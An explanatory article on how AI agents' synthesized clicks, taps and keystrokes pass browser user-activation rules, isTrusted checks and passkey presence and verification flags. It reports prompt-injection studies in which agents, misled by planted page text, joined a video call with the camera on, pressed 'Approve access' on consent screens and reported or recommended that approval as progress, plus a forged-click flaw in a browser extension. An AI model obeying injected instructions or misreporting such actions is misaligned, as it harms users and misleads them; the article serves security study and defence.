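# Human-presence checks and AI agents that click, tap and type

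## Safeguards that assume a person is giving the input

A human-presence check is a safeguard that allows an action because it treats some input, usually a click, a tap or a touch on a sensor, as a sign that a person is acting. A browser blocks a pop-up window unless a click or key press came just before it. A passkey, the cryptographic replacement for a password, normally works only after a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. Many online payments go through after a tap on a "Confirm" button, and many logins wait for an approval on the user's phone. The assumption behind these checks held for a long time because only a person could find the right buttons on an unfamiliar screen. It no longer holds because AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software, can now produce clicks, taps and keystrokes themselves.

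Suppose a user tells an agent on a laptop to buy a train ticket to York for Friday morning, and then goes to make lunch. The agent opens the rail company's website. The browser asks whether the site may use the laptop's location, and the agent presses "Allow". The site requires an account, so the agent presses "Sign in" and the browser supplies the saved password. The agent then picks a train and presses "Pay" on the last page. The rail company now has a permission, a login and a payment. Nobody touched the laptop while the agent worked, but the company's records may look the same as if the user had pressed all three buttons.

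Agents can already type, scroll and click through ordinary web tasks. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website with a flight-booking form that included date pickers and drop-down menus. They ran seven commercial and open-source agents through the form, a shopping task and a forum task. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes. The tasks did not involve logins or payments, so the study leaves open what happens when an action triggers a human-presence check.

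### The path from finger to web page

When a person presses the mouse button over "Pay", the press passes through several layers of software before the page can react. A driver, the small program that handles a piece of hardware, reports the press to the operating system. The operating system works out which window is under the pointer and passes the click to that window's application, in this case the browser. (A key press goes instead to whichever window has the keyboard focus.) The browser then finds the button at that spot on the page and creates an event, a short record of the input that the page's script can read. Only after the script runs does the browser send a request to the rail company's server.

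Software can create input at four points on this path: in the page's script, the browser's automation interface, the operating system, or emulated hardware.

A page's script can generate a click on any button of its own page. Browsers give every event an attribute, isTrusted, which is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script did. Buchanan (2015), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, proposed adding the attribute to Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome is built on, mainly so that a browser extension named Password Alert could distinguish the user's actions from those of a page's script. The proposal describes the attribute as true "when the event was generated by a user action". This treats every event the browser generates as the user's, which was a fair approximation in 2015 but is a poor one now. Commenting on a 2014 bug report at the World Wide Web Consortium,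 which sets many of the web's technical standards, Arkadiusz Michalski had already pointed out that pages could not rule out synthetic actions by third-party software such as browser add-ons.

The automation interface exists so that developers can test websites by controlling a browser from outside. The W3C's WebDriver standard provides "virtualised device input", which lets a testing program set up a virtual keyboard, mouse, pen or touchscreen and specify what each device does at each time step. A key press takes two steps, down and up, and a two-finger pinch takes three, with two touch points moving at once. The input is meant to mimic a real device as closely as possible, because a test is of little use if the page responds differently to a customer. Browser makers may achieve this by injecting synthesized events into the browser's own event queue. The browser, rather than a page script,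 generates the resulting events, so they count as trusted. Many agents send input this way, using tools that Wang and colleagues describe as wrappers around either an automation library such as Playwright or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface through which developer tools control Chrome.

Programs can also generate input through the operating system. On Windows, Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* documents a function that takes a list of keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks and inserts them into the keyboard or mouse input stream. Raymond Chen (2010), in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, called it "just a backdoor into the same input mechanism" that the drivers use. The function has no information about where the input will go, because higher layers decide that, as they do for a real mouse. Windows lets a program inject input only into programs whose integrity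 level, a ranking of how far Windows trusts them, is equal to or lower than its own. This keeps a low-ranked program from clicking in an administrator's tools, but it doesn't prevent an agent that runs at the same level as the browser from sending input to the browser.

Windows could hardly remove the interface that lets programs synthesize input, because accessibility software depends on this kind of access. A person who cannot use a keyboard may speak commands aloud, and a program has to turn them into key presses. Synthesized input can therefore come directly from a person's commands, which is one reason banning all of it would be a bad substitute for knowing who is acting.

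On Linux, a program can work at a still lower level by creating a virtual keyboard or mouse. The Linux kernel documentation's *uinput module* describes the part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, that allows this. The kernel delivers the virtual device's events to other software along the usual path. One of the examples creates a virtual mouse and moves the pointer diagonally in 50 small steps. The program sets the device's name, vendor number and connection type, so these details don't prove that a mouse is physical. A USB gadget that presents itself as a keyboard can do much the same from outside the machine.

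Agents differ in which of these methods they use, and a single agent may switch between them. Wang and colleagues found that Browser Use and Manus sent individual keystrokes, while ChatGPT Agent pasted text with a keyboard shortcut. Claude for Chrome changed the contents of a text field directly by default, but switched to keystrokes when it was instructed to type. Skyvern, an open-source agent, inserted most of a long text programmatically and typed only the last 20 characters.

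A check can use only the information that reaches its own layer. The rail company's server receives network requests, the page's script receives browser events, and the browser receives whatever the operating system passes up. A check can catch a click that software creates above it, as the browser can with a click from a page script. A click that software creates below the check arrives by the same route as one from a finger, and the check cannot tell the two apart for certain unless a lower layer attached a label and every layer in between preserved it. Timing and movement may still suggest that an agent is acting, but they support only a guess based on behavior and do not record where the input came from. For agents that work through the screen, commonly called *computer use agents*, *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) concludes that logs and outside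 systems cannot reliably attribute an action to the agent or to the user.

### Five things a gesture may show

Even a real finger on a real button is evidence of several different things, which are easy to run together.

A press may show only that some input occurred, since a cat walking over a keyboard in an empty room can produce one. A touch on a security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop and holds passkeys, suggests that a person is present, but a flatmate's finger works as well as the owner's. A fingerprint reader can establish that it is the right person, but that person may not be paying attention. Someone typing a letter might hit Enter just as a dialog box appears and accept it without reading it. A person can also pay attention to an action without authorizing its result. For example, a traveler at a ticket machine reads the screen carefully and presses "Continue", expecting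 to see the total on the next page, but the machine charges the card.

A gesture may show that input occurred, that a person is present, that they are the right person, that they are paying attention to this action, and that they authorize it. Most everyday checks measure something near the start of that list and infer the rest.

W3C's *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn), the standard behind passkeys, defines user presence, user verification and user consent separately. A test of user presence is typically a touch, and its result is yes or no. User verification, by PIN or fingerprint for example, is meant to distinguish individuals, but people who share a device's PIN or have all enrolled their fingerprints on it can count as the same "user". User consent is more demanding than either, since it means that the user has read and understood the prompt and agrees with the request.

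The same standard defines an "authorization gesture" as a physical interaction by which a user provides consent, and for which a simple test of presence may be enough. A yes-or-no reading from a touch sensor is then taken to mean that the user has read and understood a prompt. This is optimistic even for people, who often click through prompts without reading them. Agents add a further problem, because the definition requires the gesture to be "performed by a user", and the sensor or the software behind it has to ensure that it is. Some hardware does this fairly well, but a button on a screen does not.

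The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in its 2025 guidelines on digital identity. A phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so a face match does not necessarily show that the owner meant to log in. In such cases NIST requires an explicit step, such as tapping "a software or physical button". The two kinds of button are much alike for a person holding the phone, but an agent operating the screen can press only the software button.

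When the agent presses "Pay" on the laptop, the press shows little more than that input occurred. It isn't evidence that the user is present, and the user is in fact making lunch, not looking at the payment page. But ten minutes earlier the user typed a request for a ticket to York, and may well have authorized this purchase by doing so. Older safeguards took a press as evidence that a person was there, and took that person's presence as evidence that they had decided to act. An agent can carry out a user's real decision while the user is away, and its press is poor evidence of both the user's presence and the decision.

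### Where unwanted input comes from

The user in the example wanted all three presses, but checks matter when input is unwanted. Unwanted input has four recurring sources: a web page's script, another program on the device, the user's own agent making a mistake, and a hijacked agent.

Many web pages once used scripts to open unwanted advertising windows. Browsers now allow certain features only after one of a short list of user actions. WebKit's *The User Activation API*, from the project behind Apple's Safari, says this restriction prevents pages from spamming people with pop-ups and other intrusive dialogs.

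NIST asks login systems to establish intent so that it is harder for anyone to use a person's authenticator (the device or program that holds the login key) without that person's knowledge, "such as by malware on the endpoint". The authenticator itself has to establish the intent, which makes sense if the laptop around it may be compromised. Windows' integrity levels also partly defend against other programs on the device, including malware.

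An agent can make a mistake without an attacker being involved. Typically, a model picks a spot on a screenshot and surrounding software then delivers the click, but the page can change in between. In an example from AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a button moves 80 pixels down after the agent has captured the screen. The agent's calculation is correct for the screenshot, but the click lands on whatever now occupies the old spot. Keyboard input can go wrong in the same way. If an agent prepares to press the space bar on "Open report" and a dialog box opens with the focus on "Cancel", the space bar presses "Cancel". On a rail site, a mistake like this could turn a refundable ticket into a non-refundable one, and the confirmation would look normal.

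*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) argues that such errors are a security weakness as well as a performance problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that ends up misusing it on someone else's behalf. Here, the agent misperceives the screen and authorizes an action it would otherwise have refused. The paper also shows that an attacker can exploit these errors deliberately. Some attacks therefore fall between a mistake and a hijacking, because the agent is still trying to do what its user asked.

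A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, usually because of prompt injection. The agent's language model receives both the user's request and the web pages, emails and reviews it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in a page, and the agent may carry it out. For example, an advertisement beside the train times might include an instruction to add a gift card to the order.

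Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026. Some of the agents, including those in Firefox and Microsoft Edge, took no actions on pages. Four could type into a page at the user's request: ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Gemini in Chrome. The researchers then asked these four to do whatever the page instructed, as a mild stand-in for an injection. Atlas complied and the other three declined. This result is weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed, because the user made the request to obey the page and the researchers did not try to find a clever injection. The more useful finding is that the refusals came from the models' guardrails, and the browser around the model would have let the action through.

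The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading or operating another. It prevents a script on a hostile page from pressing "Pay" on the rail company's page, but an attacker can get around it by placing text on the hostile page that leads an agent to go to the rail site and press the button. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery, and judge it possible in all four of the agents that act on pages, given a working injection. If the agent clicks using the automation interface or the operating system, the rail site also receives the click as a trusted event, which a page script cannot produce.

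Designers of the older checks had in mind page scripts, other programs, and remote thieves with a stolen password or card number. They did not plan for software that the user installs on purpose, allows to control the whole screen, and usually wants to succeed. A check that blocked every software-generated press would stop a hijacked agent, but it would also stop the agent from buying a ticket the user asked for. If the check allows the agent's presses, actions for the user and actions for an attacker come from the same program, by the same route, with the same privileges.

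## Browser rules that require a recent click or key press

A browser checks for a recent click, tap or key press before it lets a page open a pop-up window, fill the whole screen or write to the clipboard. User activation is the browser's record of this input, and it is the same whether a person or an agent pressed the button. When the agent pressed a button while buying the ticket, it therefore allowed the rail company's page to do these things.

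The WHATWG, a standards group run by the main browser makers, maintains these rules as part of the HTML Standard. According to the standard's *User interaction* chapter, which covers user activation, the rules exist to prevent abuse of features "that could be annoying to users", such as pop-ups and phone vibration. The blog text/plain (2020) counts the check among the weakest protections against malicious websites and the simplest to build. Even so, browsers use it to guard some fairly serious features. In Chrome, a click or key press can let a page ask for a file to upload, launch another application, or read a username and password that the password manager has filled in.

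When Chrome's engineers submitted a redesign of the mechanism for review at the W3C, a reviewer asked whether the features that require a recent click or key press were all about equally harmful, on a scale from annoyance to a serious privacy or security violation. Mustaq Ahmed, one of the engineers, listed the features in Chrome and warned that other browsers behaved differently. The harms clearly differ, since an unwanted phone vibration is a much smaller problem than an exposed password.

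### What the browser records

Each window, including each frame (a page embedded in another page), has a last activation timestamp. It starts at positive infinity, meaning the window has never received qualifying input. Qualifying input sets it to the current time. When a page uses up the activation, the browser sets the timestamp to negative infinity. The source file *useractivation.rs* in Servo, an experimental browser engine, quotes the Standard's definition of the two infinite values.

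The infinities look odd, but they make two simple comparisons work. Let *t* be the last activation timestamp and *d* the time that an activation lasts, which each browser chooses for itself:

- The window has sticky activation if now ≥ *t*.
- The window has transient activation if *t* ≤ now < *t* + *d*.

Before any input, *t* is positive infinity, so the window has neither sticky nor transient activation. Just after a click it has both, and once *d* has passed it has only sticky activation. If the page uses up the activation, *t* becomes negative infinity. The window keeps its sticky activation because the current time is still later than *t*, but it loses its transient activation because *t* + *d* is also negative infinity.

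Only a few kinds of trusted events, which the browser itself generates, can set the timestamp. flackr quotes the list in *Can we make user activation consistent between pointer types?*: a key going down, a mouse button going down, or a finger or pen lifting off the screen. The Escape key and the browser's own shortcuts do not count. The Standard seems to require a finger to lift so that swipes don't activate the page. Mouse movements and scrolling do not count either because they may not be intentional, according to MDN's *Transient activation*. The "click" event is not on the list because pressing the mouse button activates the window before the click is complete. The browser updates the timestamp before it passes the event to the page's script, so the script can use the activation immediately.

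A press activates the window that receives it, every window that contains that window, and any window embedded in it with the same origin (roughly, from the same site). A press on the rail company's page therefore doesn't activate another company's advertisement inside that page, but a press on the advertisement also activates the rail company's page.

Using up an activation affects more windows than the click or key press that created it. The browser goes through every window in the tab's page, whatever its origin, and sets the window's last-activation timestamp to negative infinity unless it has never been activated. WHATWG designed it this way to stop a malicious site from nesting many frames and getting a pop-up out of each from a single click.

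*User Activation v2*, the explainer for Chrome's redesign, gives examples of features that need different levels of activation. Vibrating a phone requires only sticky activation in Chromium, so one press at any time since the page loaded is enough. Going full screen requires transient activation but does not consume it, so a page can do it repeatedly until the activation expires. Opening a pop-up requires transient activation and consumes it. In WebKit, Safari's engine, opening the payment sheet or sharing something to another application also consumes it. In an example from WebKit, a page shares some text and then tries to open a window in response to the same click, and the second call fails.

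### A few seconds in a page that an agent is using

In Chrome, transient activation lasts five seconds, which the blog text/plain last verified in June 2025. Suppose an agent is looking for trains on the rail company's page, which contains a script that opens advertising windows whenever the browser allows it.

| Time | What happens | Timestamp afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The page loads and the script tries to open a pop-up | +∞ | Chrome refuses |
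| 10 s | The agent presses "Search" | 10 s | The page has transient activation until 15 s |
| 11 s | The script opens a pop-up | −∞ | Chrome allows it and consumes the activation |
| 12 s | The script tries to open a second pop-up | −∞ | Chrome refuses |
| 20 s | The agent presses "Later trains" | 20 s | The page has transient activation until 25 s |
| 21 s | The script opens another pop-up | −∞ | Chrome allows it and consumes the activation |
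| 30 s | The agent presses "Select" | 30 s | The page has transient activation until 35 s |
| 36 s | The script tries to open a pop-up | 30 s | Chrome refuses because the time has run out |

The table would be the same for a person. A burst of clicks does not help the script much, because unused presses merge into a single activation, as Ahmed and Medley explain in *Making user activation consistent across APIs*. Typing helps more, because an agent that enters a passenger's name one keystroke at a time renews the activation with each letter. An agent that changes the field's contents directly presses no key, so it should not renew the activation.

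The time limit has always been a compromise. Ahmed (2019) agreed that it was "not ideal", since a slow connection can make a legitimate action miss the deadline. But without a limit, a malicious page could wait minutes or hours after a press and then go full screen.

Part of this protection remains when an agent does the clicking and typing. A script still cannot open pop-ups from a page that receives no input, including one in a tab that the agent opened and then left. A page that the agent does use can open at most one pop-up per click or key press. These limits hold whoever provides the input, because the script cannot produce it itself.

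The rule also relies on a person watching the screen. WHATWG expects the activation to last a few seconds at most so that the user can "possibly perceive the link" between the press and what the page then does. Someone who presses "Search" on a rail site and gets a casino advertisement can guess that the site opened it. They will probably close the window, and may buy their next ticket somewhere else. If an agent presses the button while the user is away, nobody is there to make the connection or be annoyed by it. The agent may notice the new window in its next screenshot, but it could just as easily mistake it for the next step of the booking. The advertisement's text may also reach the agent's model, which would give attackers another place to put instructions.

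Even with a person present, the timestamp shows only when they pressed something, not which button it was or what its label said, so a press on "Search" can unlock something that has nothing to do with searching. Malicious sites exploit this by displaying something tempting to click and using the click to open a pop-up. In a worse version, which text/plain describes as gesture jacking or gesture laundering, a page prompts the visitor to press a key and opens another site in a new window, where the same key press, which the visitor meant for the first page, confirms a transaction. Agents seem a natural target for such tricks because most of their job is pressing whatever a page appears to need.

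### What isTrusted separates

When a page's script calls a button's click() method, the button does what it normally does, but the event is untrusted and does not activate the window. A script can therefore submit the rail company's search form this way, but doing so does not give it permission to open a pop-up.

Input injected from outside the page can count as trusted. In *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, Daniel (2023) asked Chromium's engineers for help with an extension that let people control the browser without a mouse or keyboard, complaining that pages mostly ignored its clicks because they were untrusted. Dave Tapuska, a Chromium engineer, suggested the debugger interface, which can inject input into the browser. Daniel agreed that it produced trusted events but objected that it was designed for debugging and got in the way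 of ordinary use. When another developer suggested trusting everything that extensions do, Tapuska replied that this would redefine the `isTrusted` attribute and that a separate interface requiring permission would be better.

Browser makers rely on automated input counting as trusted. *Test for click activation trigger*, a page on Searchfox from the test suite that they share, has instructions for a tester to click anywhere in the document. The page also loads the suite's automation driver so that software can do the clicking, which is useful only if automated clicks activate the page. The HTML Standard also defines an optional command that lets a testing program use up a window's activation.

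The isTrusted attribute therefore fails as a test for humans. Daniel's extension would have relayed a real person's decisions, but its clicks were marked untrusted, while an agent's clicks can be marked trusted when no person is present. The attribute can identify clicks made by scripts, but telling people from machines requires other evidence, such as how the pointer moves.

### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

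In July 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that the security company Manifold Security had found in Claude for Chrome, the AI company Anthropic's browser extension. Part of the extension runs on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, and waits for a click on a button meant for new users. The button carries the name of a task, and a click opens Claude's side panel with the prompt for that task already loaded. Because the extension skipped even the narrower check, isTrusted, any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could add such a button, forge a click on it and start a task that the user had never asked for.

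The attacker could not choose the prompt freely. In April another security company, LayerX, had reported a flaw it named ClaudeBleed, which let other extensions send Claude any text. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three are practice exercises, and three operate the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The remaining three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. In the Gmail task, Claude also looks for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*.

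The damage a forged click could do depended on the approval mode. In the default mode at the time, "ask before acting", the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It raised the rating to 9.6 for users who had chosen "Act without asking", because the task then ran without a prompt.

Manifold reported the flaw on May 21, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day. Anthropic then closed the report, saying that its existing internal report on ClaudeBleed already covered the underlying problem and would stay open until the problem was completely fixed. But Anthropic had marked that internal report as resolved by June 9. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on July 7, and found that the check was still missing. The flaw was still unpatched as of July 14.

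It's unclear whether a later version has fixed the flaw. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the extension's full release in August, doesn't mention it. The announcement does say that Claude now approves actions it considers safe unless the user switches this off. A separate model, called a classifier, compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. This is a sensible defense against instructions hidden in a web page, but it may be less useful against a forged click, because the request itself is forged and reading the user's email would match it.

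Anthropic should check isTrusted if it doesn't already, because the check would take about one line of code and would reject clicks that another extension's script creates in the page. It would still accept clicks sent through the debugger interface or the operating system, and it wouldn't show that the person who clicked knew which task would start. An extension that controls claude.ai can also change what the user sees there, so even a real click on that page is weak evidence of what the user wants.

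Later findings suggest that the problem is bigger than one missing line. In November 2026, Gal Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop application. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on a different computer signed in to the same account. The extension could also approve the prompts, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the design. Other companies' products have this problem too. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covered a September demonstration in which one extension took over AI features in five products built on Chromium.

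### Buttons that are not part of the page

User activation often comes just before a second check. At least in Safari, a user must press something on a website's page before the site can ask to send notifications. The browser then shows its own prompt with buttons to allow or refuse. Because the prompt belongs to the browser, the page's script can't read it or press its buttons, even with click().

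Whether an agent can press such a prompt depends mostly on how it sends input. An agent that acts through scripts in the page can reach only the page. An agent that sends mouse and keyboard input to a tab through the automation interface is generally limited to the page too, although automation tools also have commands that set a site's permissions directly, so that no prompt appears. An agent that sends input through the operating system can press anything visible on the screen, including the browser's prompts and other applications' dialogs, unless the operating system protects them. The browser's maker decides whether an agent built into the browser can press its prompts. The agent that pressed "Allow" when the browser asked about the laptop's location was therefore probably working through the operating system.

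Keeping an agent away from the browser's permission prompts gives limited protection, because browsers save the user's answers. If a user has once allowed Google Meet to use the camera, the browser doesn't ask again at the next meeting. An agent that can click buttons on the page can then show the camera feed to a stranger by clicking "Join".

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel website, City-Explorer, posted comments on it as an attacker would, and gave agents harmless tasks such as summarizing a page. They wrote the comments as help with the task rather than instructions to abandon it, for example by claiming that a page was out of date and linking to a newer version. One comment claimed that the agent could write a better summary if it joined a video meeting. Do Browser, an agent that runs as an extension in the user's everyday browser, joined the meeting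 with the camera and microphone on, and explained that it did so to "get a better summary".

The camera case was a single demonstration, and it worked only because the user had already given Google Meet permission. No agent in the study pressed a browser's permission prompt. The success rates come from separate experiments on the agent Browser Use, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that sent the agent to another site or stopped it from working succeeded in 90–100% of trials, and attacks that stole a local file or posted on social media succeeded in 80–100%. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complicated attacks for a particular model, so these figures reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often a first attempt would work.

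Those experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and some newer agents are much harder to mislead. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, attacks written by professional testers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.6% of cases where they reached the model, and against the newer Opus 5 in 3.8%. With the extension's full safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the trend is encouraging.

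Agents without such safeguards can still do very badly, as *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, June 2026) found with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The experiments tested consent screens, where an online service asks an account holder whether to give another company's application access to the account. A consent screen serves the same purpose as a permission prompt, but it is an ordinary web page, so any agent that can press a button on a page can approve it.

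In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that work could not continue until someone cleared an access review, and recommended the "default positive option". The agent followed the link, pressed "Approve access" and reported the approval as progress. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's future billing events. Agents completed the unwanted action in all 73 attack runs, 53 in the first scenario and 20 in the second. In 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the malicious one, no agent attempted the action.

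More careful wording did little to help. The consent screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged" in every run, and in ten runs it also asked the reader to review the request before approving, but the agents still approved. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize an approval, and 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

The test was easier for the attacker than many real services would be, because the server did not require a password or a second confirmation. The note was also direct and easy to see. On an earlier version of the pages, a vaguer note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 4 of 10 runs. Even so, an isTrusted check on the "Approve access" button probably would not have helped, because agents of this kind operate the browser from outside the page.

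In the defense that worked, the service ignored the click and compared each request with a list of what the user's task authorized, which Hossen had supplied before the agent started. The service rejected the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs with this defense on, and it allowed every request named in the user's task. But the attacker's note could still influence the user through the agent. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with the defense on, the agent's final report recommended approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would press the button in person, and the browser would record the click as a trusted event.

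## What the presence and verification flags of passkeys prove

A website that doesn't want to rely on a click can ask for a passkey. The response includes cryptographically signed data with two flags about the person. User presence (UP) means that someone interacted with the authenticator, the device or program that holds the passkey. User verification (UV) means that the authenticator checked who that person was, for example by fingerprint or PIN. The signature is very hard to forge, but it only confirms what the authenticator reported, and some authenticators report checks they never made.

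### From challenge to signature

Suppose the rail company has replaced its passwords with passkeys, and the agent presses "Sign in". The company is now the relying party, meaning the website that asks for a signed answer and relies on it. Under W3C's WebAuthn standard, the login then takes six steps:

1. The company's server generates a challenge, a long random number that stops anyone from reusing an old answer.
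2. The page's script passes the challenge to the browser and can also say whether it wants user verification.
3. The browser records the challenge and the page's origin, computes a hash of this record (a short digital fingerprint), and sends the hash to the authenticator along with the site's domain name.
4. The authenticator finds a passkey for that domain and tests for the user's presence, typically by waiting for a touch. If the site requires verification, it also checks a fingerprint, face or PIN.
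5. The authenticator writes the results into the flags and signs them, together with the hash, using the passkey's private key.
6. The server checks the challenge, the origin, the domain and the flags, and verifies the signature with the public key that it stored when the user registered the passkey.

The standard calls this exchange a ceremony, a term for a network protocol that counts people as participants alongside computers. The person performs step 4. An agent can press the button that starts the process, and software handles the rest.

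Much of a passkey's protection doesn't depend on who is at the keyboard. If a hijacked agent ends up on a fake copy of the rail site, the authenticator has no passkey for the fake domain and signs nothing. An agent that types passwords has no such protection. The domain check doesn't help when an attacker's instructions send the agent to the real rail site.

### Two bits about the person

WebAuthn Level 3, the current version of the standard, became a W3C Recommendation on August 25, 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. The standard's test of user presence cannot involve a fingerprint match or a PIN, because those count as user verification.

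W3C defines user verification as the process by which an authenticator "locally authorizes" the creation or use of a passkey. It doesn't tell the website who the user is. If two logins with the same passkey both have the UV flag, that shows only that the same user, or someone who shares that user's PIN, performed both.

What the authenticator signs is short:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

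The symbol ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. The client data are the browser's record of the challenge and origin, and SHA-256 is the hash function. In a login, the authenticator data usually take up 37 bytes: 32 for a hash of the domain name, one for the flags and four for a counter that can help detect copied passkeys.

Each flag is one bit of the flags byte. According to MDN's *Authenticator data*, UP is bit 0 and UV is bit 2, so when set they add 1 and 4 to the byte's value. Bit 3 adds 8 if the passkey can leave the device that created it, and bit 4 adds 16 if a backup currently exists. Both bits are normally set for a synced passkey, which a service such as Apple's iCloud Keychain copies to all of a user's devices. Programmers write the byte in hexadecimal, with the prefix 0x.

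| Flags byte | Sum | What the authenticator reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0x01 | 1 | Someone was present |
| 0x05 | 1 + 4 | Someone was present, and it verified them |
| 0x19 | 1 + 8 + 16 | Someone was present, and the passkey is synced |
| 0x1D | 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 | Someone was present, it verified them, and the passkey is synced |

The rail company therefore learns two bits about the person in front of the laptop. The other flags don't record how the touch or PIN entry was produced, and there is no flag for an agent.

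The standard requires servers to reject any login without the user-present (UP) flag. Waite (2024) confirmed in a discussion among the standard's developers that the setting for requiring presence at login is permanently on. The server rejects a login without the user-verified (UV) flag only if the website marks verification as "required". If the site marks it as "preferred" or "discouraged", the server should ignore the flag.

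A site that sets user verification to "preferred" may not get it. In 2023 an Apple engineer explained on WebKit Bugzilla, the bug tracker for Safari's engine, that a Mac without an available fingerprint sensor asks for the user's password only if the site requires verification. Someone using a laptop with the lid closed may therefore log in without any check of who they are. A report of an earlier bug on the same tracker described a test version of Safari that, with the lid closed, completed a second login "without user interaction", although it correctly left the UV flag off.

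### The authenticator marks its own test

The website never receives the fingerprint or the PIN, so a break-in at the rail company can't expose them. But the company also can't repeat the test, which the authenticator runs itself, and receives only the authenticator's report of the result.

W3C's Web Authentication standard describes a range of authenticators. At one extreme, the authenticator is part of the browser, and its report may be no more trustworthy than anything else the browser sends. At the other, it is a separate device with secure hardware. The website receives data in the same format from both. The standard also warns websites not to count user verification (UV) as a login factor the first time a passkey reports it, because they have no reason yet to trust that authenticator's checks.

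Whether an agent could pass the test depends on where the test happens and what kind of input the agent can send. In the table, "browser-level input" means input sent through the browser's automation interface, which generally reaches only web pages.

| Authenticator | What the test consists of | Browser-level input | Operating-system input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key with a touch sensor | A touch on the key | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |
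| Phone or laptop, with a fingerprint or face | A reading by a physical sensor | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |
| Phone or laptop, with a PIN | Digits entered in a system dialog | Normally cannot pass | May pass if the agent has the PIN and the dialog accepts its input |
| Password manager running as software | Often a click while the vault is unlocked | Depends on where the prompt appears | Can often pass |
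| Virtual authenticator for testing | A setting | Passes, but only with test passkeys | Passes, but only with test passkeys |

A security key registers a touch only when a finger is on its sensor, so a message from the laptop can't substitute for one. The user verification (UV) flag can be weaker evidence than the user presence (UP) flag, because many keys have no keypad and the user types the PIN on the laptop. An agent that had the PIN might be able to enter it, but the login would still require a touch.

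On phones and laptops, what user verification proves depends on the method. An agent can't put a finger on a sensor or a face in front of a camera, but anyone or anything that supplies the correct PIN passes. In a developers' discussion that Nico (2025) started, *Handling UP=false/UV=false from Apple's Automatic Passkey Upgrade during credential creation*, a participant called My1 wrote that ordinary remote-control software can reach the Windows PIN dialog without administrator rights. This is one person's report and may not hold for every version of Windows. If it is right, a correct PIN on such a computer shows that someone or something had the PIN, not that a person was sitting there.

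When someone logs in on a laptop with a passkey on their phone, an agent that controls only the laptop can't complete the test, even if the phone accepts a PIN. An agent that controls both devices might be able to.

### Password managers that report a check they skipped

Many people keep their passkeys in a password manager that runs as a browser extension. *Known Issues*, a page on the developer reference site passkeys.dev, lists products that don't follow the standard on user verification. They include the browser extensions of 1Password, Bitwarden, KeePassXC and Okta Personal, which set the user verification (UV) flag without performing the check, even when the website marks verification as required. 1Password's native application does perform the check and sets the flag accurately, so the same flag can mean different things in two products from one company.

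The list may be out of date, because the products update often. It was still current enough in May 2026 for fria (2026) to start a privacy forum discussion about it, *Many Password Managers Don't Properly Support Passkeys*. fria accused the password managers of "actively lying", while others suspected that the companies wanted to spare users repeated prompts.

Bitwarden's history suggests that this was at least part of the reason. The company added a verification prompt to its extension, then decided to withdraw it temporarily after complaints, according to *Bitwarden Passkeys No Longer Working*, a thread on its user forum. A user later complained in a forum request, *Standards Compliant Passkey User Verification*, that Bitwarden never prompted for verification.

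Some users see no problem with this. In the thread *Passkey User Verification Independent of Vault Unlock Method*, one argued that a PIN on a security key protects against someone who finds the key in the street, but that the owner of a password manager has already proved who they are by unlocking it. Another participant read the standard as requiring an authenticator to set the flag truthfully, so that the website can decide what to do.

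The first argument was reasonable when only the owner used the unlocked browser, but it's much weaker when an agent uses it too. If the user unlocks the password manager at 9 a.m. and the agent logs in to the rail site at 3 p.m., the flag indicates that the authenticator verified the user for this login, when it actually did so six hours earlier for something else. A manager that reported 0x19 instead of 0x1D would be just as convenient, and the rail company could then choose to ask for more verification.

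The UP flag has a similar problem. If the manager tests for presence with a button in a window, an agent that sends input through the operating system can press it. An agent with only browser-level input may be unable to reach the window, unless the manager draws its prompt inside the web page.

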